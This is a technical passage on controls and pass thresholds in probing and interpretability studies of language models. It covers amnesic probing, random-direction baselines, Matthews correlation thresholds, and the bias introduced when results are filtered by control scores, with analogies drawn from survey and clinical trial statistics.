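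On a third task, counting how deeply brackets are nested, INLP removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions. A transformer lost 59% of its above-chance accuracy when 100 random dimensions were removed instead. The difference was much clearer when only 32 directions were removed, with a loss of 83% for INLP and 4% for random directions. The study also removed single random directions that carried about as much variation as the probe's direction, and the loss was at most 0.4%. Matching the variation in this way would answer the objection to mean projection.

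In one run, after INLP removed 23 directions, a new probe performed at chance on the odd-or-even task, but the model still solved it. The model may have used a nonlinear form of the information that linear probes can't detect. So when removing a feature doesn't change the model's performance, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, even if a new probe performs at chance.

Comparing against random directions doesn't protect against overfitting. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), removing three fitted directions from a 4,096-dimensional space halved the accuracy of a classifier for a model's failures on medical questions, while removing random directions had no effect. But when the researchers fitted the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Like feature controls,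 directions chosen for removal need to be tested on data that wasn't used to fit them.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for a behavior it calls derailing, once on each half of its data. Removing this direction reduced derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed answers. The random removal changed the wording of more than 40 answers in each test, so it did affect the model, but it barely changed how often the model derailed.

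Some recent work still omits the random-direction control. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing the direction for one kind of moral concern harms the model's performance on text about that concern more than on text about others. This is some evidence against general damage, but the paper acknowledges that, without this control, it can't rule out a generic effect of the intervention.

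A large effect on the probe does not show that the model is affected. In the truthfulness experiment described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues found that removing the components that ranked high only for the probe shifted its reading about five times as much as removing the shared components, but changed far fewer of the model's answers.

### Replacing a feature instead

Removing a feature produces activations that may not correspond to any sentence. For example, an English subject must be either singular, as in "the boy with the keys", or plural, as in "the boys with the keys". Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) therefore compared removing a feature with switching it to its other value in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*.

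Separately trained probes measured whether the target feature in BERT's edited activations had changed as intended (completeness) and how far another feature had stayed the same. The second measure is called "selectivity" in this work, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure. When the target feature was the subject's grammatical number, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preserving the number of a nearby noun. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to switch the subject's number, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

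This is a good argument for switching when a feature has a natural opposite. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to removal, because the checking probes were trained only on ordinary activations, and a removal counted as complete only if those probes assigned equal probability to singular and plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar activations may explain the low scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measures to compare four switching methods on Llama 3 8B.

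### Control tasks for interventions

Hewitt and Liang's random-label control can't be applied directly to removal. A probe predicts the random labels by recognising words, so removing the directions the probe uses removes information about which word is present. Elazar and colleagues point out that this would harm word prediction whether or not the model used parts of speech.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted the idea to interventions that switch a feature. Their benchmark contains 29 grammatical tasks with pairs of sentences such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". The intervention replaces one component of the first sentence's activation b with that of the second sentence's activation s:

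b′ = b + (s · a − b · a)a,

where a is a direction of length 1. If a captures the number of the subject and the model uses it, the model should now prefer "are".

The effect was measured as a log odds-ratio, which is 0 if the intervention doesn't change the odds. If the model first gives "is" nine times the probability of "are", and after the intervention gives "are" nine times the probability of "is", the effect is ln(9 × 9) ≈ 4.4.

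Most methods choose a from the activations alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains it to make the model produce the desired word. It might therefore find a direction that forces this output even if the model never normally uses it that way. To test this, Arora and colleagues replaced the target words with arbitrary ones. In a task about gender, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". The model has no reason to connect gender with these words, so a method that succeeds is forcing outputs instead of finding an existing mechanism. Subtracting the control effect from the real one gives a selectivity score:

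| Method | Pythia-410M: effect / selectivity | Pythia-6.9B: effect / selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.24 / 3.96 | 9.95 / 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.69 / 4.20 | 3.42 / 3.79 |
| Difference between averages | 3.22 / 3.33 | 2.91 / 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effects, but on these two models it is less selective than an ordinary probe. It also found effects in a newly initialised model that had learned no grammar. Its raw score is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a feature.

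More flexible interventions make this worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that transform the activations and then swap part of the result between two inputs. If the swaps change the model's answers as a proposed algorithm predicts, a researcher concludes that the model follows that algorithm. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions and with no limit on the transformation's complexity, any network can be made to pass this test for any algorithm.

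Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that researchers can often find the transformation from limited data, although the proof doesn't show this. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a nonlinear transformation, the swaps worked perfectly on Pythia models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the debate about powerful probes. An intervention can change a model's answers because of how researchers trained the transformation, so a randomly initialised model is a useful baseline here too.

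### Present use and future preference

Amnesic probing shows whether a model's current answers depend on a feature, while ambiguous fine-tuning shows which of two features the model comes to use when it learns a new task. For example, BERT may need part-of-speech information to predict words but still use a surface feature when it is fine-tuned on labels that fit both the surface feature and part of speech.

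The difference matters for what counts as a successful removal. Earlier critics objected that a model could be fine-tuned to use a feature even after its removal. Canby and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter if the question is what the model already uses. They are right that later layers can't always use what a newly trained classifier can. But if a new linear probe still finds the feature easily, the later layers might be using it too, so an unchanged score doesn't show that they don't.

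Researchers could also remove each feature from a classifier after ambiguous fine-tuning, which could help explain a linguistic bias score near 0. Either removal should have little effect on a classifier that guesses, while both should affect one that follows different rules on different sentences. The directions to remove would have to come from data in which the two features vary independently. The features always occur together in the ambiguous training set, so a direction fitted to one would fit the other equally well.

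## Scoring the control and setting the pass threshold

Researchers have to choose a *pass threshold*, the score a model must reach on a feature control before they count the model as representing the feature. Warstadt and colleagues set theirs at 0.7 on the Matthews correlation, which they also used for the linguistic bias score.

### The Matthews correlation

The numerator of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is TP × TN − FP × FN, the product of the two counts of correct answers minus the product of the two counts of errors.

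Suppose the test has 1,000 sentences with each label. A classifier that tosses a coin gives about 500 answers of each of the four kinds, so the two products cancel and the score is about 0. A classifier that guesses 1 nine times out of ten answers 1 for about 900 sentences with each label and 0 for the other 100. Both products are then about 900 × 100, so the score is again about 0. The score is about 0 whenever the answers are unrelated to the labels.

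The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0/0 for a classifier that always gives the same answer, and by convention this counts as 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020) justify the convention in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* by replacing the two zero counts with a tiny number ε and letting it shrink. The numerator shrinks in proportion to ε and the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so the ratio goes to 0.

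Chicco and Jurman prefer this measure to accuracy mainly because accuracy can be misleading on unbalanced data. If 90% of the sentences had the label 1, always answering 1 would be 90% accurate but have a correlation of 0. Feature controls have equal numbers of both labels, so accuracy would work nearly as well. The correlation is still convenient because it puts the control and the bias score on the same scale.

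### What 0.7 means in accuracy

Let a be the share of sentences labelled 1 that the classifier gets right, and b the share for sentences labelled 0. With equal numbers of each label, the formula simplifies to

MCC = (a + b − 1) / √(1 − (a − b)²).

If the errors are spread evenly, the correlation is twice the accuracy minus 1, as with the bias score, so a correlation of 0.7 means 85% accuracy. If all the errors are on sentences labelled 0, a is 1 and the correlation is √(b / (2 − b)). The correlation then reaches 0.7 when b is about 66%, which makes the overall accuracy about 83%.

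| Matthews correlation | Accuracy, errors spread evenly (%) | Accuracy, all errors on one label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 85 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 95 |

The 0.7 rule is therefore more lenient towards one-sided errors, but the difference is too small to matter much. A classifier with 84% accuracy and evenly spread errors scores 0.68 and fails, while one with 83% accuracy and all its errors on one label just passes.

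Warstadt and colleagues describe the controls as a test of whether a model represents a feature well enough for fine-tuning to produce an effective classifier, but they don't explain why 85% accuracy counts as effective and 80% does not.

A score of 0.7 also doesn't show how the classifier reached it. The classifier may read the feature correctly in 70% of the sentences and guess in the rest, getting half of those right, for an accuracy of 85%. It may handle some sentence patterns perfectly and be at chance on others. Or it may rely on a different property that matches the label in 85% of the test sentences. Scores for each sentence pattern would help distinguish these cases.

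### What a bare pass does to the bias score

One task pairs "the main verb ends in -ing" with "the sentence contains *the*". Suppose a model can read the main verb in only 70% of sentences, which is just enough to pass, but detects "the" perfectly. Its bias score is about 0.7 if it follows the linguistic rule whenever it can read the verb and guesses otherwise, and −1 if it always follows "the".

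The scale for this model runs from −1 to 0.7, and its midpoint is −0.15 instead of 0. A classifier that tries the linguistic rule on half the sentences and follows "the" on the other half scores

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.15.

To score 0, it would have to try the linguistic rule on 59% of the sentences.

Guessing may be too generous an assumption. On the control, a classifier that can't read the verb has nothing else to go on, but after ambiguous training it can fall back on "the". A classifier that follows the linguistic rule wherever it can and falls back on "the" elsewhere scores only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The table gives both versions for several control scores, assuming evenly spread errors and a perfect surface feature:

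| Linguistic control score | Highest possible bias score: guessing / falling back | Bias score with no preference: guessing / falling back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 | −0.25 / −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.4 | −0.15 / −0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.8 | −0.05 / −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

With a pass threshold of 0.5, a model could follow the linguistic rule at every opportunity and still score 0.

This affects how to read scores near the middle of the scale. Warstadt and colleagues define a score of 0 as showing neither bias, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* describes any score above 0 as an overall linguistic bias. Both readings assume that the model represents the two features about equally well. For example, Samuel and colleagues found an average score of −0.10 for BERT. That would be a slight surface preference if BERT's control scores were all perfect, but a slight linguistic preference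 if its linguistic controls had only just passed.

Scores near −1 are safer to interpret. Even in the "falling back" version, a model that passes the control at 0.7 and has no preference scores −0.3, so a lopsided scale can't by itself produce the strong surface preferences of the models with little pretraining. Those models' control scores for main verbs and irregular verbs were also close to the ceiling, where the scale is nearly symmetrical.

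The scale can skew the other way if the surface control is weaker. If both controls score 0.7, the scale is symmetrical again but shorter. In the guessing version, the midpoint is half the difference between the linguistic and surface control scores, so a limit on this difference would address the problem more directly than a minimum for each score.

### Two kinds of mistake

A threshold that is too low passes models that don't represent the feature, and one that is too high fails models that represent it but make some mistakes.

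The claim being tested determines whether it is worse to wrongly admit a model or wrongly exclude one. Warstadt and colleagues argue that models represent linguistic features long before they prefer them. A wrongly admitted model would look like evidence for this, because it would seem to represent the feature without using it. A strict threshold is therefore the cautious choice for their argument, although it leaves fewer results from the models with the least pretraining.

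A strict threshold, however, makes it easier to conclude that a model lacks a feature, so researchers shouldn't use "failed the control" and "does not represent the feature" interchangeably.

### Excluding chance

The least demanding threshold only rules out guessing. *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* explains that the Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones, and that its square equals the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of items n. For a guessing classifier, chi-squared averages about 1, so the correlation typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 test sentences.

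A threshold of 0.03 would therefore exclude nearly all guessing, yet it corresponds to an accuracy of only 51.5%. The 0.7 rule requires a strong result, not just a statistically significant one. Even in the earlier example with only 40 verbs, a score of 0.7 is more than four times the chance variation of about 0.16.

A model can also beat chance for reasons unrelated to the feature. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a probe used a 70-billion-weight model's activations to predict whether the model's answer would derail. From layer 16 onward, this probe beat all 200 probes trained on shuffled labels. But the same kind of probe, trained on a 1-billion-weight model that never derailed, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72. This was because the prompts that made the larger model derail were also more ambiguous, and the smaller model represented the ambiguity.

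A threshold based on shuffled labels would have passed the small model easily. The larger model's plateau was 14 points higher, which is better evidence that its activations held something beyond the ambiguity of the prompt. But the larger model may simply extract more detail from the same prompt, as acknowledged in the study.

### Looking for a gap in the scores

If most models score close to 1 and the rest score far lower, any threshold in between gives the same result. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023), in *Mini Minds*, fine-tuned small BabyLM models on tasks from the Mixed Signals Generalization Set. The models scored above 0.9 on every feature control except the one that tests for the control construction. For the other features, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 give the same result.

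Such a gap depends on which models are in the study. Adding models with intermediate amounts of pretraining could fill it, and a threshold that seemed natural would then divide similar models. Some collections of scores have no gap to begin with. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) expresses how well language models match brain activity as a fraction of the best score that the reliability of the brain data would allow. The number of results that pass falls steadily as the threshold rises:

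| Minimum fraction of the ceiling | Results that pass (of 2,304) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,042 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 809 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 395 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 107 | 5 |

The number of results that passed depended mostly on the threshold. By contrast, all 108 checks of the brain data's own reliability passed at thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.

The choice of control can matter even more. None of these 2,304 results beat the highest-scoring control, but 435 beat the average of the top controls.

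Another option is to plot the share of items that fall below each threshold and choose the value where the curve bends. *What's in a Name?* (2026) classifies drug names by whether a language model relies on the affix, the stem or the whole name, and labels a name "no signal" if its scores are below a threshold. The share of names labeled "no signal" rises sharply as the threshold goes from 0 to 0.1, and more slowly after that. The paper uses 0.1, which it calls "conservative but non-degenerate".

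This reason is fairly weak, since a bend in the curve doesn't show that names above it have a real signal. The stronger support is that affixes and whole names remained the most common categories at every threshold from 0.05 to 0.20. The study's claim about which categories dominate therefore doesn't depend on the exact threshold, though the share of names in each category does.

### Working back from the comparison

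Researchers can also ask how accurate the control has to be for the later comparison to make sense. Suppose they want a model with no preference to score within 0.05 of 0 on the bias scale. If the classifier reads the surface feature perfectly and guesses when it can't read the linguistic one, the linguistic control score must be at least 0.9. If it falls back on the surface feature instead, the score must be at least 0.95.

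A threshold of 0.7 is enough for a rougher question, such as whether a score of −0.9 reflects a surface preference. This is the best justification for the 2020 rule, although Warstadt and colleagues do not give it. Their main contrast is between models that nearly always follow the surface feature and one that often doesn't, and a shift of 0.15 or even 0.3 wouldn't remove that difference.

This is the only method here that connects the threshold to what the researchers want to conclude, but it assumes that a model detects the feature about as well in the ambiguous task as in the control. The two tasks use different sentences, so the calculated limit is approximate.

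### Fixing the threshold in advance

A researcher who has already seen the main results can choose a threshold that favors a particular conclusion, even without meaning to. Writing the rule down beforehand prevents this. *Experience Rot* (2026), which compares experienced AI agents with novices, fixed its exclusion rules before running most of its conditions. It removed 136 of 12,624 episodes, 127 of them because the agent never succeeded at the earlier task meant to give it experience. The exclusion resembles a feature control, because an agent without the experience can't show what the experience does.

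A rule fixed in advance can still be too weak. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) examined three models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It tested whether they represent and use 63 features that experts calculate from such recordings, such as the power in a frequency band. With five clinical tasks, this gave 945 combinations of model, task and feature. Before the study, the researchers had registered these conditions for a pass:

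- The probe's R², the share of the feature's variation that it accounts for, had to be at least 0.04.
- It had to be at least 0.01 higher than for probes trained on shuffled values or random numbers.
- The best layer had to beat the second-best by at least 0.002.
- For features with several components, no single component could account for more than 90% of the total R².

The researchers applied the conditions to validation data, which they kept separate from the data for the final results. Of the 945 combinations, 98 failed and were labeled "not encoded". For the other 847, the researchers removed the feature from the activations, much as in amnesic probing. Removal had a confirmed effect on the model's performance in 648 cases. The remaining 199, where no effect was confirmed, were labeled "encoded-only".

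An R² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. The threshold of 0.7 used by Warstadt and colleagues corresponds to an R² of 0.49, which is about twelve times as much explained variation. The low threshold makes little difference for frequency-based features, since their median R² was between 0.7 and 0.85. But if a feature barely passes and removing it has no effect, that may be because there was very little to remove, not because the model ignores the feature.

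The condition about layers makes the combination fail when two neighbouring layers represent a feature equally well, even if a probe can read the feature almost perfectly from both. "Not encoded" is therefore too strong a label for a failure. Registering a condition in advance guards against adjusting it to fit the results, but doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

### Cases near the line

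*Steerable but Not Decodable* used two thresholds for its probes. The correct answer had to be among a probe's top ten at least 10% of the time, and the probe had to beat its random-label control by at least 0.05. The paper justifies the 0.05 margin by its small test sets, some with only 80 to 150 examples, and advises against reading much into smaller differences on them.

That is a sensible reason, but 0.05 is too low for it. With 136 examples and scores around 0.3, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 0.06, so a probe with no real advantage could often pass. The examples also aren't independent, because each word or country appears in eight differently worded prompts.

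In two cases, a few answers decided the result. On the task of naming a country's capital, the probe on one version of Mistral passed with a score of 0.118, or 17 correct answers out of 144. Three fewer would have put it below 0.10. The prompts covered only 18 countries, so a change on a single country could have reversed the result. On the task of naming a word's first letter, the probe on one version of Llama scored 0.331 and its control 0.309. This difference of three answers counted as a failure, and four more correct answers by the probe would have made it a pass. The study's clearest results don't depend on so few answers, since their margins over the control were 0.2 or more.

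With thousands of test sentences, such sampling error is usually smaller. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) derive confidence intervals for the correlation in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* and warn against comparing scores without them. For a score of 0.7 on 10,000 independent sentences, with errors spread evenly, the 95% interval is about 0.69 to 0.71. But if a classifier labels each verb the same way in every sentence and there are 40 verbs, the test has only about 40 independent items. One of their methods, which allows for the correlation's uneven spread near its limits, then gives an interval of about 0.41 to 0.86, so a classifier that passes at 0.7 could have a true score well below the threshold.

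These intervals only describe uncertainty about the test items, but another fine-tuning run could also produce a different classifier. Suppose a model's control score averages 0.75 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single run falls below the 0.7 threshold about 31% of the time. With the same standard deviation, a model that averages 0.65 passes about 31% of the time. Averaging ten runs reduces both error rates to about 6%.

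In the 2020 study, each linguistic feature appeared in five ambiguous tasks, each with four amounts of inoculation, so a low score on a single linguistic control run removed 20 results for that model and learning rate. If the same model passed the control at another learning rate, the failure is better evidence about the fine-tuning than about what the pretrained model represents.

Repeating the controls would have been feasible. They made up 351 of the 3,471 runs, so running each one five times would have increased the total by about 40%. Repeating only the borderline cases would take fewer runs, but researchers would have to repeat narrow passes as well as narrow failures. Repeating only the failures would give unlucky models another chance without removing any that passed by luck.

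*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a check that would suit repeated controls. The study measures features of how AI agents behave, and the check is meant to keep only those that are stable for a given model. For each model and task with at least five recorded attempts, the study randomly splits the attempts in half and averages the feature in each half. If the halves disagree, the average depends too much on a few attempts. Researchers could split repeated control runs the same way and see whether the same models pass in both halves.

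## Checking whether the filter has biased the conclusion

Warstadt and colleagues filtered their results by control score. If a pretrained model scored below 0.7 on the control for a feature at a particular learning rate, they excluded every result for that model and learning rate on any task involving the feature. The plot that summarises all 20 tasks leaves these results out, and the plots for individual tasks show them as gray points.

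A filter like this can create a difference between models, or hide one, if it removes more results from some models than from others.

### What the filter removes

Each combination of model and learning rate has 80 ambiguous runs, because there are 20 tasks and four amounts of inoculation. A linguistic feature appears in five of the tasks and a surface feature in four, so the losses are:

| Failed controls | Ambiguous runs removed (of 80) |
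|---|---|
| One surface feature | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| One linguistic feature | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| One of each | 16 + 20 − 4 = 32 |
| Two linguistic features | 2 × 20 = 40 |

(The 4 in the third row are the runs on the task that pairs the two failed features, which would otherwise count twice.)

One low score can therefore remove a quarter of a combination's results. The same model's runs at the other two learning rates are kept, so the average may still include a task but use fewer runs for it.

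The failures were mostly on adjectives and the control construction, in models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words. A model that fails the controls for both features loses half its results, leaving 40 runs, all on irregular verbs or main verbs. If all six of the models with the least pretraining failed both controls at every learning rate, the filter would remove 18 × 40 = 720 of the study's 3,120 ambiguous runs, all from those six models. The models with more pretraining would keep their results on all four linguistic features, so the averages for the two groups would cover different tasks.

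### An example with two tasks

Suppose researchers test a small and a large model on an easy task, E, and a hard one, H. The small model fails the control for H.

| | Task E | Task H | Filtered mean | Mean if the small model would have scored −1 on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | −0.8 | Removed | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Large model | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference | 0 | | 0.3 | 0.4 |

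The filtered mean rises from −0.8 to −0.5 only because one task is included in only one model's mean. On the only task where both models have a score, they behave identically, so the rise is not evidence that the large model has a weaker surface preference.

If the small model would have scored −1 on H, the unfiltered means differ by 0.4, so the filter has also narrowed the gap in behaviour between the models. The filter biases the comparison in favour of the large model if the question is about task E, and in favour of the small model if the question is about both tasks.

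The direction of the error depends on the scores. If the large model had scored −1 on H, its filtered mean would have been −0.9, and more pretraining would seem to strengthen the surface preference. In general, when the small model passes only E, the difference between the filtered means is

(L_E − S_E) + w(L_H − L_E),

where L and S are the large and small models' scores on each task, and w is the share of the large model's results that come from tasks the small model failed. The first term is the difference on the shared task. The second term compares the large model with itself on two tasks, so it is not evidence about the small model at all. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the RoBERTa study, w would also be 0.5 for a comparison between a model that passed every control and one that failed both adjectives and the control construction.

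### Features dropped before the main study

Warstadt and colleagues had already dropped several linguistic features that their models did not seem to represent, including the one about words with opposite meanings.

This exclusion keeps the comparison between models balanced, because the same features are missing for all of them. But it affects the claim that models represent linguistic features long before they prefer them. RoBERTa-base could recognise opposites after about 30 billion words of pretraining, and no model pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer could. A preference for linguistic features also begins to appear between those amounts, so for opposites there may be little or no gap between representing and preferring. The study's evidence for a large gap comes from features that models learn early, which is partly why the researchers selected them.

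### The same problem in survey experiments

Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment alike on average. If researchers then remove people because of something the treatment affected, the remaining groups may no longer be alike. In the RoBERTa study, the amount of pretraining is the treatment, passing the control is one of its effects, and the bias score is the outcome.

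Survey researchers often do something similar with a manipulation check, a question that tests whether people understood the text they were given. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped people after a check of this kind. They show that the practice can bias a result even when equally many people fail under each treatment. Their counterexample has three equally common types of people:

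| Type | Passes under treatment 1 | Passes under treatment 2 | Outcome under either treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | 1 |
| B | Yes | No | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The treatment has no effect on anyone's outcome, and two thirds pass under each treatment. But the people who pass under treatment 1 are B and C, with an average of 0, and those who pass under treatment 2 are A and C, with an average of 0.5. Dropping the failures produces an effect of 0.5 from nothing. (The paper prints this difference with a minus sign.)

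Aronow and colleagues also repeated a survey on nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. Each person read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory had a 90% chance of success, and that a conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. The original study had dropped everyone who failed a question about this comparison, and reported that support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional strike's chance of success fell. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, support was practically the same at 70% as at 45%. Many of the people who failed the question had mistaken the moderate disadvantage at 70% for a large one. Dropping them therefore removed people who favored the nuclear strike because they thought it was much more likely to succeed, which was a reason the study was meant to examine.

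Failure rates were almost the same at the two extremes, 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one group and 63.7% in the other. Similarly, two language models could each fail one control in nine, but if one failed on adjectives and the other on sentence length, their averages would cover different tasks.

Dropping people who fail a check does not bias the result if the check comes before the treatment, because the treatment cannot affect who passes. It only narrows the group that the result applies to. Researchers who study pretraining could get close to this by selecting features with a model that is not part of the comparison.

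Language-model studies also have an advantage over surveys because researchers can run every task on every model and see which tasks all the models pass. Each person in a survey receives only one treatment, so nobody can tell who would have passed under the others.

### Why a failed result may have no meaning

Warstadt and colleagues defend the filter on the ground that a model can't have a preference between two features unless it represents both.

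Statisticians face a very similar problem when a trial measures patients' quality of life after a year, because some patients may die before then. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, call a dead patient's outcome "truncated by death" and argue that it is not a missing value, because no hidden value exists. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) contrasts this with censoring, in which the outcome exists but nobody recorded it, as when a living patient stops answering letters.

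The defence is a good reason not to count a failed run as a preference, but for the same reason, we can't just compare the averages of the remaining runs. If a drug keeps very ill patients alive, its survivors may have a lower average quality of life than survivors in the other group, even if the drug made nobody worse off. The comparison is meaningful only among patients who would survive whichever treatment they received. Statisticians call the difference in that group the survivor average causal effect. For language models, the counterpart is the difference on tasks where every model passes the controls.

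The parallel with death is also imperfect in two ways. First, a classifier still gives answers when its model failed the control, so we can compute a bias score even if there is no preference to measure. Second, someone who wants to know whether a model will rely on a surface feature in practice needs that score, and doesn't have to know whether the model had an alternative.

A model can also pass a control by luck or fail it despite representing the feature. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) studies the equivalent errors in surveys. In one experiment on recognising false news, people read a list of tips and then answered three questions about them. About 82% answered each question correctly, but only 66% answered all three correctly.

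A simplified calculation shows how much such errors can matter. Suppose that people who missed the tips always fail, and that people who understood them pass each question with a probability of 0.89, independently of the others. If 92% understood, the expected pass rates are

0.92 × 0.89 ≈ 0.82 for one question and 0.92 × 0.89³ ≈ 0.65 for all three,

which is close to what happened. Keeping only people who passed all three would then exclude over a quarter of those who understood. Nakamura and Imai's own method allows for lucky passes as well and estimates the true share from three checks, provided that their errors are independent once a person's understanding and background are taken into account. They also estimate that more people understood the tips than passed all three questions, and they show that without such assumptions the bias from filtering can be large and go in either direction.

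Applying this to feature controls would require three different controls per feature and many more than 13 models. The controls also might not be independent, since a bad learning rate could make a model fail all three.

### Comparing only the tasks that all models pass

The most direct check is to recalculate the averages using only the tasks whose controls every model passed. In the two-task example, only task E remains, and the difference is 0.

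Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested models on questions that combine two facts. To name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model has to retrieve the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. They scored a model on a question only if it had answered correctly about each fact separately, and they required it to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

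The scores depended heavily on the type of question. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of questions correctly when the intermediate step was a country, but only 5.7% when it was a year. About 96% of the 7,232 questions involved a year, so GPT-4o's overall score was 7.6%.

With differences this large, the mix of questions can decide a comparison. Suppose two models both combine facts correctly for 80% of the country questions and 6% of the year questions, but one knows more facts about years:

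| | Country questions kept | Year questions kept | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with few facts about years | 100 | 100 | 86 of 200 (43%) |
| Model with many facts about years | 100 | 1,900 | 194 of 2,000 (9.7%) |

The better-informed model appears to reason far worse, even though both models combine the facts they know equally well. Yang and colleagues call comparisons across different subsets "misleading", and compared models only on questions where every model knew both facts. On these questions, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

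*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) uses a similar filter to compare model sizes. When a model can solve each step of a two-step problem separately, it still fails the full problem 72% of the time for Llama 3 with 1 billion weights and 39% for the version with 405 billion. If each model is scored on the problems that pass its own filter, the larger one probably keeps more of the difficult ones, so the improvement on problems that both keep could be greater than 33 points. It could also be smaller, because the failure rate varied between tasks from 20% to 100% for a model with 3 billion weights, and the two models may have kept different proportions of each task. Finding out requires scoring both models on the problems that both keep.

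The RoBERTa study's main contrast holds up fairly well under this check. Models pretrained on 100 million words or more generally passed the controls, so the filter left nearly the same tasks for the 1-billion-word models and RoBERTa-base. The filter therefore can't explain why only RoBERTa-base showed a somewhat consistent linguistic preference.

The smaller models are harder to assess, but the task that pairs irregular verbs with title case gives some evidence. On that task, RoBERTa-base needed the fewest inoculating examples, and the models pretrained on 1 million words never followed the linguistic rule, although they could learn to recognise irregular verbs. More pretraining therefore helps even when the mix of tasks stays the same.

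On average, the 10-million-word models switched to the linguistic rule at about the same amount of inoculation as the 100-million-word models, but the filter may have biased this comparison. If it removed the 10-million-word models' results on adjectives and the control construction, the averages may be similar partly because they leave out the tasks that were hardest for those models. Comparing both groups on irregular verbs and main verbs would show whether the similarity is real.

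The weakest model limits which tasks a shared subset can include. If a model with very little pretraining fails most of the controls, researchers can compare all the other models only on the few tasks it passed. They can avoid this by comparing two models at a time, but each pair then has its own set of tasks, so the difference between models A and C may not equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

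### Varying the threshold

The next check is to repeat the analysis with a lower and a higher pass threshold, for example 0.5 and 0.9 in place of 0.7.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a knowledge filter in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They studied facts that change, such as who heads a company. Language models often name the previous holder of a position, even when adding a date to the question brings out the current one. To exclude facts that a model had never learned, the researchers kept a record only if the model gave the newer answer an average log-probability of at least −3 per word piece (a probability of about 5%) when the question included a date. They fixed this threshold before the main analysis.

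Among the records each model kept, the share in which it knew the newer answer but preferred the older one was:

| Model | Knows the newer answer but prefers the older (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1 | 3.3–4.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1 | 6.3–8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5 | 7.8–9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 9.6–11.1 |

The four models ranked in the same order with thresholds of −2.5 and −3.5 (probabilities of about 8% and 3%), so the ranking doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

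However, a ranking can be stable across thresholds even when the filter has biased it. If the small model in the two-task example scored 0.1 on the control for H, every threshold from 0.2 upward would remove the same result, and the filtered means would stay at −0.8 and −0.5. This check becomes less informative as the gap between passing and failing scores widens, and is most useful when many control scores lie close to the threshold.

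Any change in the result is informative. Researchers should then check which runs crossed the pass threshold, because the average may have changed only because one task dropped out, not because stricter controls had a general effect.

### Bounding the missing results

Researchers may have no score for a failed task, for example because they skipped the ambiguous runs after a low control score. They can still calculate how much the missing score could change the conclusion.

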